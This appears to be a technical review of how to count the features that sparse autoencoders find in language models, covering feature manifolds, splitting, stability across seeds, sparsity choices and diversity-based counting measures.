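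The circles also affect what models do. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", then replaced the position on the circle with another day's. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation.

Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples, and they were unsure whether such features are rare or their method missed them. An irreducible feature also need not be continuous. In their plots, the days of the week sat at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between.

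### What covering does to a count

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask whether common curves could use up latents that would otherwise find rarer features ("manifold" is the general term for curves and surfaces). They treat training as a problem of allocation. If feature $i$ is present on a share $p_i$ of inputs and gets $n_i$ latents, the SAE minimizes

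$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i n_i = m,$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains on that feature. If every feature is discrete, one latent is enough for each, and a dictionary of $m$ latents finds the $m$ most common features.

For continuous features, they assume that the loss falls gradually, as $n_i^{-\beta}$, and that frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The number of features with at least one latent, $F(m)$, then grows as

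$$F(m) \propto \begin{cases} m & \text{if } \alpha < \beta,\\ m^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} & \text{if } \beta < \alpha.\end{cases}$$

In the second case, latents accumulate on the common curves. In one simulation, only the most common feature was continuous, and a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features. The other 97 million latents were therefore all on that continuous feature.

An ideal family count would count each curve once, however many latents covered it, and would grow with the same exponents as $F(m)$. The exponent is 0.70 when $\alpha = 0.5$, the value in the simulation, and $\beta = 0.05$, roughly what the team measured for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. It is 1 when $\alpha < \beta$. Perfect grouping would therefore remove the excess latents, but the count would still grow with the discovery of rarer features, of which this model has an unlimited supply.

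Whether real SAEs waste latents in this way is uncertain. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on a circle of fixed radius, the loss kept improving until the SAE had dozens of latents. When the radius varied, as it does in the cone-shaped weekday feature, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle. A likely reason is that a latent in these SAEs fires on everything beyond a straight boundary. Such a boundary can cut a narrow arc from a thin ring but can't isolate the same range of angles at every radius. An SAE that keeps only the $k$ largest activations makes latents compete, which might let it separate angles at any radius.

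The evidence from trained SAEs is mixed. Heavily covered curves should produce many latents with nearly identical directions, but the team found few in Gemma Scope. They also estimated $\alpha$ at about 0.5 to 0.7, based on the slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 at which the firing frequencies of Gemma Scope latents fall with rank. But they define the slope as $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative and put these SAEs in the first case, where covering doesn't slow discovery. Both estimates are uncertain because the frequencies of latents may differ from those of features.

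### Capture, shattering and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways latents can represent a curve. In capture, a small fixed set of latents spans the whole curve, and their activations vary along it. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch. In dilution, many redundant latents cover overlapping stretches, and the set of active latents keeps changing along the curve.

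In one experiment, SAEs with 512 latents were trained on artificial mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four latents were active per input. With fewer active latents, the shapes were split into pieces, and with more, they became diluted. The number of latents per shape therefore depends on sparsity as well as dictionary size.

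The team then trained five kinds of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. For concepts such as colour, temperature and weekday, they added the most useful latents one at a time and measured how much of the concept's curve the latents explained together. If an SAE had captured the curve, improvement would have stopped when the number of latents roughly matched the number of dimensions in the curve's space. It continued well past that point, so the team concluded that these SAEs dilute curves. Among the latents for calendar years, some followed the last digit and fired once every ten years, while others followed the decade. A dictionary can therefore divide one curve in two ways at once, and a family-finding method might count these as two families.

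Finding the latents that belong to a curve requires a rule that works even if they never fire together. Bhalla and colleagues borrow the Ising model from physics. Let $s_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big),$$

where $h_i$ accounts for how often each latent fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two latents tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for the other latents. Latents with strong couplings of either sign go into the same group. This could reunite siblings such as "they" and "he", which ordinary co-activation misses.

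In a test on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature, the couplings and a measure of conditional co-activation both separated the concepts clearly. Decoder similarity, which Engels and colleagues had relied on, did not. The test was very small, and strong negative couplings don't show that a feature is continuous, because latents for different breeds of dog would also exclude each other.

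### Blocks of directions as the unit

A block-sparse featurizer avoids regrouping by making a group of directions the unit from the start. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, divide the dictionary into $G$ blocks of $b$ directions each. In the simplest version, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{q} + \sum_{g \in K} \mathbf{D}_g \mathbf{z}_g,$$

where $\mathbf{D}_g$ contains the directions of block $g$, $\mathbf{z}_g$ is a list of $b$ coordinates, and $K$ is the set of $k$ blocks whose coordinates have the greatest length. That length measures how strongly the feature is present, and the position within the block gives its value, such as which colour. As *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) points out, an SAE is the special case $b = 1$.

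On artificial mixtures of known shapes, the best-matching block recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, while a single SAE latent recovered about 53%. On DINOv3, an image model, Fel and colleagues found that describing an activation to a fixed accuracy took fewer bits with blocks than with individual latents, partly because it takes fewer bits to specify which blocks are active. For example, choosing 10 blocks out of 10,000 takes about 111 bits, while choosing 30 latents out of 30,000 takes about 338. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. Even with 16 directions available, the average block used only about three dimensions.

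A clear example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 with neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. SAE latents divided the angles more finely than the neurons do, but a single block stayed active for all of them. Counting blocks instead of latents would therefore give one feature for curve orientation rather than one for each slice of angles.

But Fel and colleagues still choose $G$ before training, and reconstruction keeps improving as $G$ grows, so the total number of blocks, like the total number of latents, is not a count of features. The same applies to the 75 groups in the models used by the follow-up, *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026). Blocks can also split, as the earlier experiments on 128 known features showed. In DINOv3, the best block size fell somewhat as $G$ increased, which may mean that wider dictionaries divide features between blocks.

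### Seven days or a ring

A defender of the atomic theory could reply that a circle doesn't have to be a continuous feature, because discrete features with correlated activations can also form one. If the similarity between two days' directions depends only on how far apart the days are, and decreases with that distance, the two main directions of variation will arrange the seven days in a circle. Research by Prieto and colleagues (2026) indicates that correlations in training data can produce such arrangements. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) cite this work in *Spokes, not a Ring* and test whether anything occupies the space between the days.

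Researchers fitted a smooth ring through Llama-3.1-8B's average activations for the seven days of the week, then moved activations around it at a constant speed. In layer 2, this changed the model's output little near each day and rapidly between days. The output changed more smoothly when they intervened in layer 28, close to the output. Previous reports of smooth steering may therefore reflect the layer in which earlier researchers intervened.

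Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards the previous day. In the newer experiments, clock times shifted it by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had similar effects. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a shift of equal size in a direction outside the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours.

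Gupta and colleagues also examined 32,799 pieces of web text ending in a weekday. They found seven clusters in the activations after subtracting the effect of the preceding text, which would have shifted all seven days together. Before the subtraction, the activations seemed to fill the ring, because most of the spread came from the preceding text.

This is good evidence that weekdays are discrete in the models tested, but weekdays are an easy case for the atomic theory because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for future work.

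The atomic theory also limits how flat a circle of discrete features can be, because it doesn't allow combinations of a few atoms to cancel out. Any three directions in a plane have a combination that cancels out, so if an input can contain two or more atoms, seven weekday atoms must each also extend outside the plane. If the differences between the days lay almost entirely within the plane, that would be evidence against the atomic theory.

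### Telling a split category from a covered curve

The feature families that O'Neill and colleagues found look more like categories than pieces of a continuous curve. In the astronomy families, children fired with the parent about 7 to 12 times as often as with one another. If latents divided up a curve, neighbouring ones should often fire together, and none would need to act as a parent. But a divided curve could also produce the astronomy pattern if one latent fired for the whole concept and each of the others covered part of it, so co-activation alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

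A better test is to compare the siblings as the dictionary grows. On a shattered curve, new latents fit between the old ones, so neighbouring directions become more similar, as in the table for the circle. A split category should stop gaining latents once each member has its own, and their directions should stay distinct. The prefix latents of Peng and colleagues behave like those of a category, since they moved apart as the dictionary grew. This test would miss a captured curve, because a few latents would span it at any dictionary size. To detect one, researchers would need to look for inputs with intermediate values, as Gupta and colleagues did, and check whether the model's behaviour changes gradually between them.

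Counting by family gives one for the weekdays whether they are separate features or pieces of one continuous feature, but the grouping is needed only if they are pieces. If the seven days are separate features, a large enough dictionary should stop at seven latents, plus perhaps one for weekdays in general, and grouping them hides real distinctions. If a feature such as colour is continuous and the SAE splits it, the number of latents reflects only how finely the SAE split it, and the whole feature is the smallest unit worth counting.

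## Whether the units survive a new random seed or another sparsity

Even a unit that does not split is useless for counting features if retraining the SAE changes it. A number called the seed determines the random weights that training starts from. If latents correspond to features of the language model, two runs that differ only in their seeds should find mostly the same latents. Changing the sparsity can also change what the latents represent, even at the same dictionary size.

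### Retraining the same dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ largest activations on each input, on one layer of Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, and both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose matched the latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

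Only 42% of the latents were shared between runs with different seeds. For a dictionary of 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. At least some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description predicted its activations well. The latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and fired on fragments of words.

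Seven more runs showed that some latents are far more repeatable than others. About 35% of latents were missing from all eight other dictionaries, compared with the roughly 1% expected if every latent had the same independent 42% chance of appearing in each one.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a similar divide in 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one dictionary, they calculated the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. This share averaged about 75%. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between. Their test is easier to pass than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder, which may explain part of the difference between 75% and 42%.

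Both teams kept the order of the training data fixed, which probably makes the runs agree more than fully independent ones would. Public collections of SAEs may not help with this test. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed.

### Activation function, size and training time

The 94% agreement that Leask and colleagues found on GPT-2 came from smaller dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that such dictionaries agree more across seeds than TopK ones do. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs at the same size. In the table, JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

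| Design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Latents found in at least 95% of runs | Latents found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |

The most repeatable design also reconstructs activations worst. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that suitable design choices can still produce high agreement, and they report an average correlation of 0.80 between the matched latents of TopK dictionaries.

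The effect of dictionary size is less clear. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as the dictionary grew. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where the share of latents present in at least 95% of runs fell from 56% at 16,384 latents to 48% at 65,536. But in layer 4 of Pythia-160M, the share rose from 42% to 63%.

Differences in training may explain some of this. Longer training increases agreement, and if two dictionaries train on the same text with the same $k$, the average latent in the larger one fires less often and so gets less training. But in the GPT-2 experiments, about 8% of latents still recurred in almost no other run even after 10 billion tokens.

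### Anchoring the dictionary to data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, try to make dictionaries repeatable by restricting where the decoder directions can point. Each direction must be a weighted average of real activation vectors. Using every vector would be too expensive, so they first cluster the vectors and keep 32,000 cluster centres. If the rows of $\mathbf{C}$ are the centres, the dictionary, with one latent per row, is

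$$\mathbf{D} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{C} + \boldsymbol{\Lambda}.$$

The weights in each row of $\mathbf{W}$ are nonnegative and sum to 1. The term $\boldsymbol{\Lambda}$ allows small departures from the averages, and a version with this term is called a relaxed archetypal SAE. Training adjusts $\mathbf{W}$ and $\boldsymbol{\Lambda}$ but leaves the centres fixed.

Their stability measure is the average cosine similarity of matched latents under the best one-to-one pairing $\pi$:

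$$\text{Stability}(\mathbf{D}, \mathbf{D}') = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)},$$

where all directions have length 1. On the image model DINOv2, with 2,000 latents, an ordinary TopK SAE scored 0.54 and the relaxed archetypal SAE scored 0.93. Both explained about 89% of the variance, so the gain in stability cost almost nothing in reconstruction.

The average similarity doesn't show how many latents two runs share. A score of 0.54 could mean that about half the latents match perfectly and the rest not at all, or that they all match loosely. The high archetypal score may depend on how the runs are initialized. In the published pseudocode, $\mathbf{W}$ starts as an identity matrix, so each initial decoder direction is one of the centres. Runs that use the same list of centres would therefore start with identical dictionaries, whatever their seeds.

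All these results come from image models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal SAEs on text and could not get competitive reconstruction.

### Too few or too many active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE learns wrong features when L0 is higher or lower. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy.

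Their smallest demonstration has five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so an input contains two on average. The first feature tends to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. The researchers then started another SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. During training, the latents for the other four features each took on a positive component of the first feature. When the researchers made the correlations negative, the component was negative instead. This is closely related to the hedging seen in narrow dictionaries, but there the SAE has too few latents in total, while here it has too few active latents.

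A larger example had 50 features, with 11 present on average. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct. The training objective favours mixtures when L0 is too low. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88. SAEs whose L0 started at 20 and came down to 11 found the right features, but those whose L0 started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many wrong ones.

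In a real model, nobody knows how many features are present on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose a guide that needs only the decoder directions, the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j} |\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)|.$$

Latents that contain parts of the same features overlap, so $c_{\text{dec}}$ should be lowest when they mix features least. In the example with 50 features, it was lowest at the correct value of 11.

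They then trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers built from a few latents worked best near the same point. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so by this standard they are too sparse.

The guide is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. In one layer of Gemma, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values. In another layer, at an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become purer while others became more mixed, which suggests that no single L0 suits every latent. Real features may also overlap, as sibling features do in some of the hierarchies discussed earlier, so the dictionary with the lowest similarity may not be the most accurate.

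A higher L0 can also make latents less repeatable. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three dictionaries of 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M at each of three sparsities. The share of latents with a match in both other runs was 64% at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and 3% at $k = 256$. At $k = 256$, most latents almost never fired, but even among the rest only about 16% were repeatable.

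This result shows why agreement between seeds isn't enough to establish that latents are correct. The correlations that distort latents at a low L0 are the same in every run, so every run could learn the same mixtures. The result doesn't refute the advice to use an L0 of around 200 on larger models, because 256 active latents may be far too many for Pythia-70M, whose activation vectors have only 512 numbers.

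Comparing latents across seeds can reveal some artefacts. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents recurred across seeds, although automated descriptions of the latents could still score well.

### Comparing sizes when L0 is wrong

L0 affects the latents, so a difference between two dictionaries of different sizes may come from L0 rather than size. Keeping L0 the same doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose a model has 100 independent features, each present on 5% of inputs, so five are present on average. A dictionary of 100 latents needs an L0 of 5 to represent them all. A dictionary of 50 latents can represent only half of them separately, of which 2.5 are present on average. If both dictionaries have an L0 of 2.5, the larger one has too few active latents and will tend to mix features, while if both have an L0 of 5, the smaller one has more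 active latents than it needs.

Letting L0 rise with size, without a rule for choosing it, can distort the growth exponent just as badly. In the TopK results for GPT-2, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 lowered the share of latents found in at least 95% of runs from 62% to 50%, with no change in size. Suppose the number of such latents would double with the dictionary if sparsity had no effect, which is an exponent of 1. If $k$ rose from 32 to 80 over the same doubling, with the same effect on the share, the measured exponent would be

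$$\frac{\ln(2 \times 0.499 / 0.619)}{\ln 2} \approx 0.69.$$

The count would appear to level off, but the larger dictionary size would not be the cause. O'Neill et al. and Peng et al. both raised $k$ along with dictionary size, so their exponents could be too high or too low for this reason.

A low L0 could also affect family counts. If many latents take on a component of the same common feature, their directions become more similar, and a fixed cosine threshold will join families that should be separate.

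### The same number or the same units

A count can be stable across seeds even if the units are not. Ordinary latents are an extreme case, because both of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries had 32,768 latents but shared only 42% of them.

Suppose two runs each give 300 families and share 150 of them. The count is the same in both runs, but together they give 450 different families, so neither list is complete. Ecologists estimate animal populations from the overlap between two rounds of trapping, and the same method would put the total at about $300 \times 300 / 150 = 600$ families. This assumes that every family is real and equally easy to find. The true number could be as low as 150 if the unshared families are accidents of training, or well above 600 if some real families are much harder to find than others.

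An auditor could use the number of deception families to tell whether a newer model has more of them than an older one, provided that the number varies less between seeds than between models. To say which families have disappeared, the auditor also needs the same families to recur across seeds. If retraining the autoencoder on the same model replaces half the families, the absence of one from the newer model's dictionary is weak evidence that the model has lost it.

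*PhysSAE* (2026) finds something similar in networks trained to solve physical equations, where the matched latents of retrained SAEs have an average similarity of only about 0.35. But when the researchers retrained the networks themselves, there was little change in a summary measure of how localised the causal effects are.

### Whether coarser units repeat better

Families could be more repeatable than latents if different seeds divide the same feature in different ways. One run might split base64 into letters and digits, and another into upper and lower case. The latents would differ, but both runs would have one base64 family.

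Gerasimov and colleagues came close to testing this by asking whether the latents that almost never recur individually still span a space that recurs. The space did recur. The main directions of variation among these latents in one run described the corresponding latents in other runs almost as well as those runs' own directions did. But the latents were spread over roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, so the result concerns one very large region rather than hundreds of separate families. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) likewise conjectures that initialization and regularization matter less for agreement on whole subspaces than for agreement on single directions.

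Gerasimov and colleagues generated synthetic data from 100 features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. Latents for the other 80 features recurred in nearly every run, while latents for those 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, although the runs recovered similar versions of the plane. Treating the plane as one family would therefore give a more repeatable unit, but it would count 20 features as one.

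The crowding results suggest that grouping might not help much where latents cluster tightly. Lim and colleagues measured each latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. A repeatable latent had closer neighbours than an unrepeatable one about 82% of the time. Matched latents also fired on largely the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches were almost uncorrelated. The members of a family grouped by direction may therefore already be among the most repeatable latents.

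Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, tested prefixes more directly by comparing SAEs trained with different seeds on artificial data with 100 features. The average similarity between runs was 0.57 for an ordinary SAE and 0.53 to 0.54 for two kinds of Matryoshka SAE, so nesting slightly reduced repeatability. However, the features had no parent-child relationships, which nesting is meant to capture. An ordered SAE, in which each additional latent forms a new prefix, scored 0.66.

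On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, the early latents of the ordered design were more repeatable than those of the Matryoshka SAEs. The ordered design lost its advantage over the version with random prefixes somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents, and its average over the whole dictionary was lower. So an inner level can be more repeatable than the dictionary around it, but how much more depends on the design and on where the level ends.

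Meta-latents can vary between runs because both the original SAE and the meta-SAE start from random weights. Retraining the meta-SAE on the same decoder directions would test only the variation that comes from the meta-SAE. Leask and colleagues found that meta-latents resemble the latents of a small ordinary SAE, and small dictionaries were more repeatable in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. Meta-latents might therefore be more repeatable too, but this is only an inference.

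### Combining several runs

Another option is to combine runs and keep only the latents they agree on. Averaging the reconstructions doesn't do this. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an ensemble of SAEs is equivalent to one SAE containing all their latents, so the list gets longer and includes latents that only one run found.

Gerasimov and colleagues built something closer to a consensus dictionary by pooling the latents of up to 96 runs, removing near-duplicates with a similarity threshold of 0.7, and keeping the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one, and automated descriptions of its latents scored slightly better. Some latents drifted towards less repeatable directions during that training, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

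The team chose the figure of 16,384, but one could instead count every latent that recurs in at least 95% of runs. That count would depend on both the data and the threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues report the shares needed to calculate it for three layers each of GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. In layer 12 of Gemma, about 9,200 latents recur this often in a dictionary of 16,384 and about 31,600 in one of 65,536, so the count grows as dictionary size to the power 0.89. Across the nine layers, this exponent ranges from 0.65 to 1.30, with a median of 0.92. Discarding seed-dependent latents therefore leaves a more trustworthy list, but its length still grows almost as fast as the dictionary.

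## What measurement would show that a count is stable

Most of the growth exponents given so far come from experiments run for other reasons, and the sparsity or the matching rule often changed along with the dictionary size. A proper test needs a counting method that gives the right answer where the answer is known, and then an experiment that varies only the dictionary size.

### Six features, nine latents

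The coloured shapes that Leask and colleagues used to explain composition make a good first check. Suppose three colours and three shapes have perpendicular directions of length 1, $\mathbf{c}_1$ to $\mathbf{c}_3$ and $\mathbf{s}_1$ to $\mathbf{s}_3$. Every input has one colour and one shape at equal strength, and all nine combinations are equally common. The right count is six. A large SAE learns nine latents instead, one for each combination:

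$$\mathbf{w}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{c}_i + \mathbf{s}_j}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The calculations on this example are original to this report. Two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.5 if they share a colour or a shape, because half of each direction is the same, and 0 if they share neither.

Single linkage at a threshold of 0.4 joins "blue square" to "blue circle" and "blue circle" to "red circle", and so on until all nine latents are in one family. At 0.7 no latents are linked, so there are nine families. No threshold gives six, because all the links have the same strength. Grouping by co-activation gives nine families at any threshold, since only one latent fires at a time.

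Any method that puts each latent in exactly one family will fail here, because "blue square" belongs with both the other blue latents and the other squares. If we let latents belong to several families, and define a family as any set of mutually linked latents that can't be made larger, a threshold of 0.4 gives exactly six families, one for each colour and each shape. With a third attribute, the same rule gives the wrong count. Three attributes with three values each make nine features and 27 combinations, but the rule gives 27 families if latents must share two attributes to be linked, or at least 36 if they need to share only one.

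A meta-autoencoder should do better, since its purpose is to take composites apart. With six meta-latents, two of them active at a time, it can reconstruct all nine directions exactly. But five are enough:

$$\mathbf{w}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{c}_i + \mathbf{s}_1}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{\mathbf{s}_j - \mathbf{s}_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

If shape 1 is the circle, the first term is one of three composites: blue circle, red circle or green circle. The second term is zero for circles and one of two differences, "square minus circle" or "triangle minus circle", for the other shapes. No coefficient is negative, so an SAE can use this code, which has an average of 1.67 active entries instead of 2. These five dictionary entries are also the minimum, because the nine directions span five dimensions.

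The meta-SAE that Leask and colleagues trained also has an offset. If the offset is the "blue circle" direction, two colour differences and two shape differences are enough, so the count falls to four. An L1 penalty would favour the six true directions over the five, with total activations of 1.41 against 1.67 on average, but their meta-SAE limits the number of active entries instead. Choosing the smallest meta-dictionary that reaches a fixed accuracy, as suggested earlier, would therefore undercount slightly. The error matters less when each attribute has more values. For ten nationalities and ten professions, 19 directions would replace 20 features, while an SAE of composites would have 100 latents. The larger problem is that a unit such as "square minus circle" isn't a property of any input.

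### Counting against a fixed list

A researcher can avoid grouping by starting with a list of concepts and counting how many of them have a latent. Templeton and colleagues did this for Claude 3 Sonnet and called it feature completeness. They gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five most active latents on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then explained what each latent fires on, and a human rater judged whether any explanation singled out the concept or some part of it. An explanation about mid-century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, while one that said "especially" Feynman just passed.

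Splitting distorts this kind of count much less. In the same dictionaries, one latent for San Francisco became two at 4 million latents and eleven at 34 million, an exponent of 0.69 over the whole range. A count from a list that included San Francisco would count the city once each time, because a latent for part of a concept is enough. The count could still miss a concept if splitting left so many latents active that none of the relevant ones ranked in the top five.

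For the coloured shapes, the count depends on which concepts the researcher lists. If the list has three colours and three shapes, the dictionary of nine composites gets a count of six, because under the rule about parts of concepts, "blue square" counts as a kind of blue. If the list has the nine combinations instead, the same dictionary gets nine, and a dictionary with separate colours and shapes probably gets zero.

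Peng and colleagues' labelled hierarchies are a stricter version because one latent has to detect the whole category. The result is therefore sensitive to splitting, as the dip in their latent for words starting with "a" showed.

Larger dictionaries covered more of the concepts that Templeton and colleagues tested, but even the largest had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs. The model could name all the boroughs when asked. The dictionary therefore limited the count, which is weak evidence of how many boroughs the model represents.

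Whether a concept had its own latent depended strongly on how common the concept was. The team tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. At each dictionary size, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. With about 12 million live latents, that is a little less than one mention per 12 million tokens. When the team rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a latent nearly coincided for the three dictionaries.

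We can therefore predict how a list-based count would grow. By Zipf's law, a rough regularity of language, the $n$th most common item is about $n$ times rarer than the most common one. If concepts follow it, doubling the live latents halves the frequency a concept needs to get its own latent, which doubles the number of concepts that are common enough. With an unlimited list, the count would therefore grow with an exponent of about 1 relative to live latents, or 0.70 relative to the nominal sizes of the Claude dictionaries. With a finite list, the count must level off as the list runs out of concepts, so a plateau doesn't show that the model has run out of features.

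Lists also leave out features that nobody thought of, such as the base64 latent for hidden ASCII text. A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

### Diversity weighted by similarity

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species. Six species of barnacle are less varied than six very different animals, yet both make six species. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, published in the journal *Ecology* in 2012, propose a family of measures that account for this. Let $p_i$ be the share of individuals that belong to species $i$, and let $Z_{ij}$ be the similarity of species $i$ and $j$, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. The version called order 2 is

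$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_{i,j} p_i Z_{ij} p_j}.$$

The sum is the average similarity of two individuals drawn at random. The result, $D$, is an effective number. If $D$ is 18, the community is as diverse as one with 18 equally common, completely dissimilar species.

We suggest applying this measure to latents. The shares could be each latent's share of the total activation, and the similarities could come from decoder directions. Suppose a dictionary has two unrelated latents with equal shares, so $D = 2$. If the second latent splits into two identical ones, the shares become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The sum is $0.5^2 + (0.25 + 0.25)^2 = 0.5$, so $D$ is still 2. If the two fragments have a similarity of 0.8 instead of 1, the sum is 0.475 and $D$ is 2.11. Without the similarities, $D$ would be 2.67 in either case. The measure is therefore split-robust for exact copies and nearly so for close ones.

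The diversity $D$ fails when latents are compositions of features. Each of the nine coloured-shape latents has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with four others and 0 with the remaining four, so the average similarity is $3/9$ and $D$ is 3, whereas the six true features would give 6. Composition raises the number of latents from six to nine but halves $D$. It also halves $D$ for ten nationalities and ten professions, from 20 to 10.

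Cosines between decoder directions also can't be used directly as similarities, because they can be negative, which Leinster and Cobbold's definition doesn't allow. Taking absolute values makes unrelated latents look slightly similar, since random directions are never exactly perpendicular. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, their average absolute cosine is about 0.029, so even an unlimited number of unrelated latents would give a diversity of only about 35. Setting absolute cosines below some threshold to zero removes this background similarity, but the diversity then depends on the threshold.

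A second difficulty is that siblings can drift apart. For $n$ equally common latents that all have the same similarity $s$ to one another,

$$D = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)s},$$

which can never exceed $1/s$. A family with a similarity of 0.5 counts as at most two units, however finely it splits. But among the prefix latents of Peng and colleagues, the median similarity fell from 0.144 to 0.008 as the dictionary grew fourfold. Twenty latents with those similarities would count as 5.4 in the smaller dictionary and 17.4 in the larger one, an exponent of 0.85 for the same 20 prefixes.

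The count also depends on the order. Order 2 gives most weight to common latents, so with one latent at 90% of the activation and ten unrelated ones at 1% each, $D$ is 1.2. Order 0 would give 11, because it weights unrelated latents equally, however rare they are. An auditor looking for rare features would need a low order.

A simpler relative already has a use in SAE research. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculate each latent's share of the total activation and define the number of effective features as

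$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

This is Leinster and Cobbold's diversity of order 1 with all similarities between different latents set to zero. It gives rare latents less weight but does not correct for splitting. In the example above, splitting one of two latents into identical halves raises $F$ from 2 to 2.83.

Bereska and colleagues tested how $F$ grows with the dictionary, using a small network trained on three artificial tasks. They varied the dictionary from half to 16 times the network's 64 hidden neurons. With an L1 coefficient of 0.01, $F$ kept growing, which they attribute to splitting. It levelled off at coefficients of 0.1 and above, although a coefficient of 10 suppressed the features entirely. The plateau is encouraging, but a strong penalty can also produce one by keeping an SAE from using its extra latents. The plateau would be better evidence if a separate test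 had shown that 0.1 was the right coefficient.

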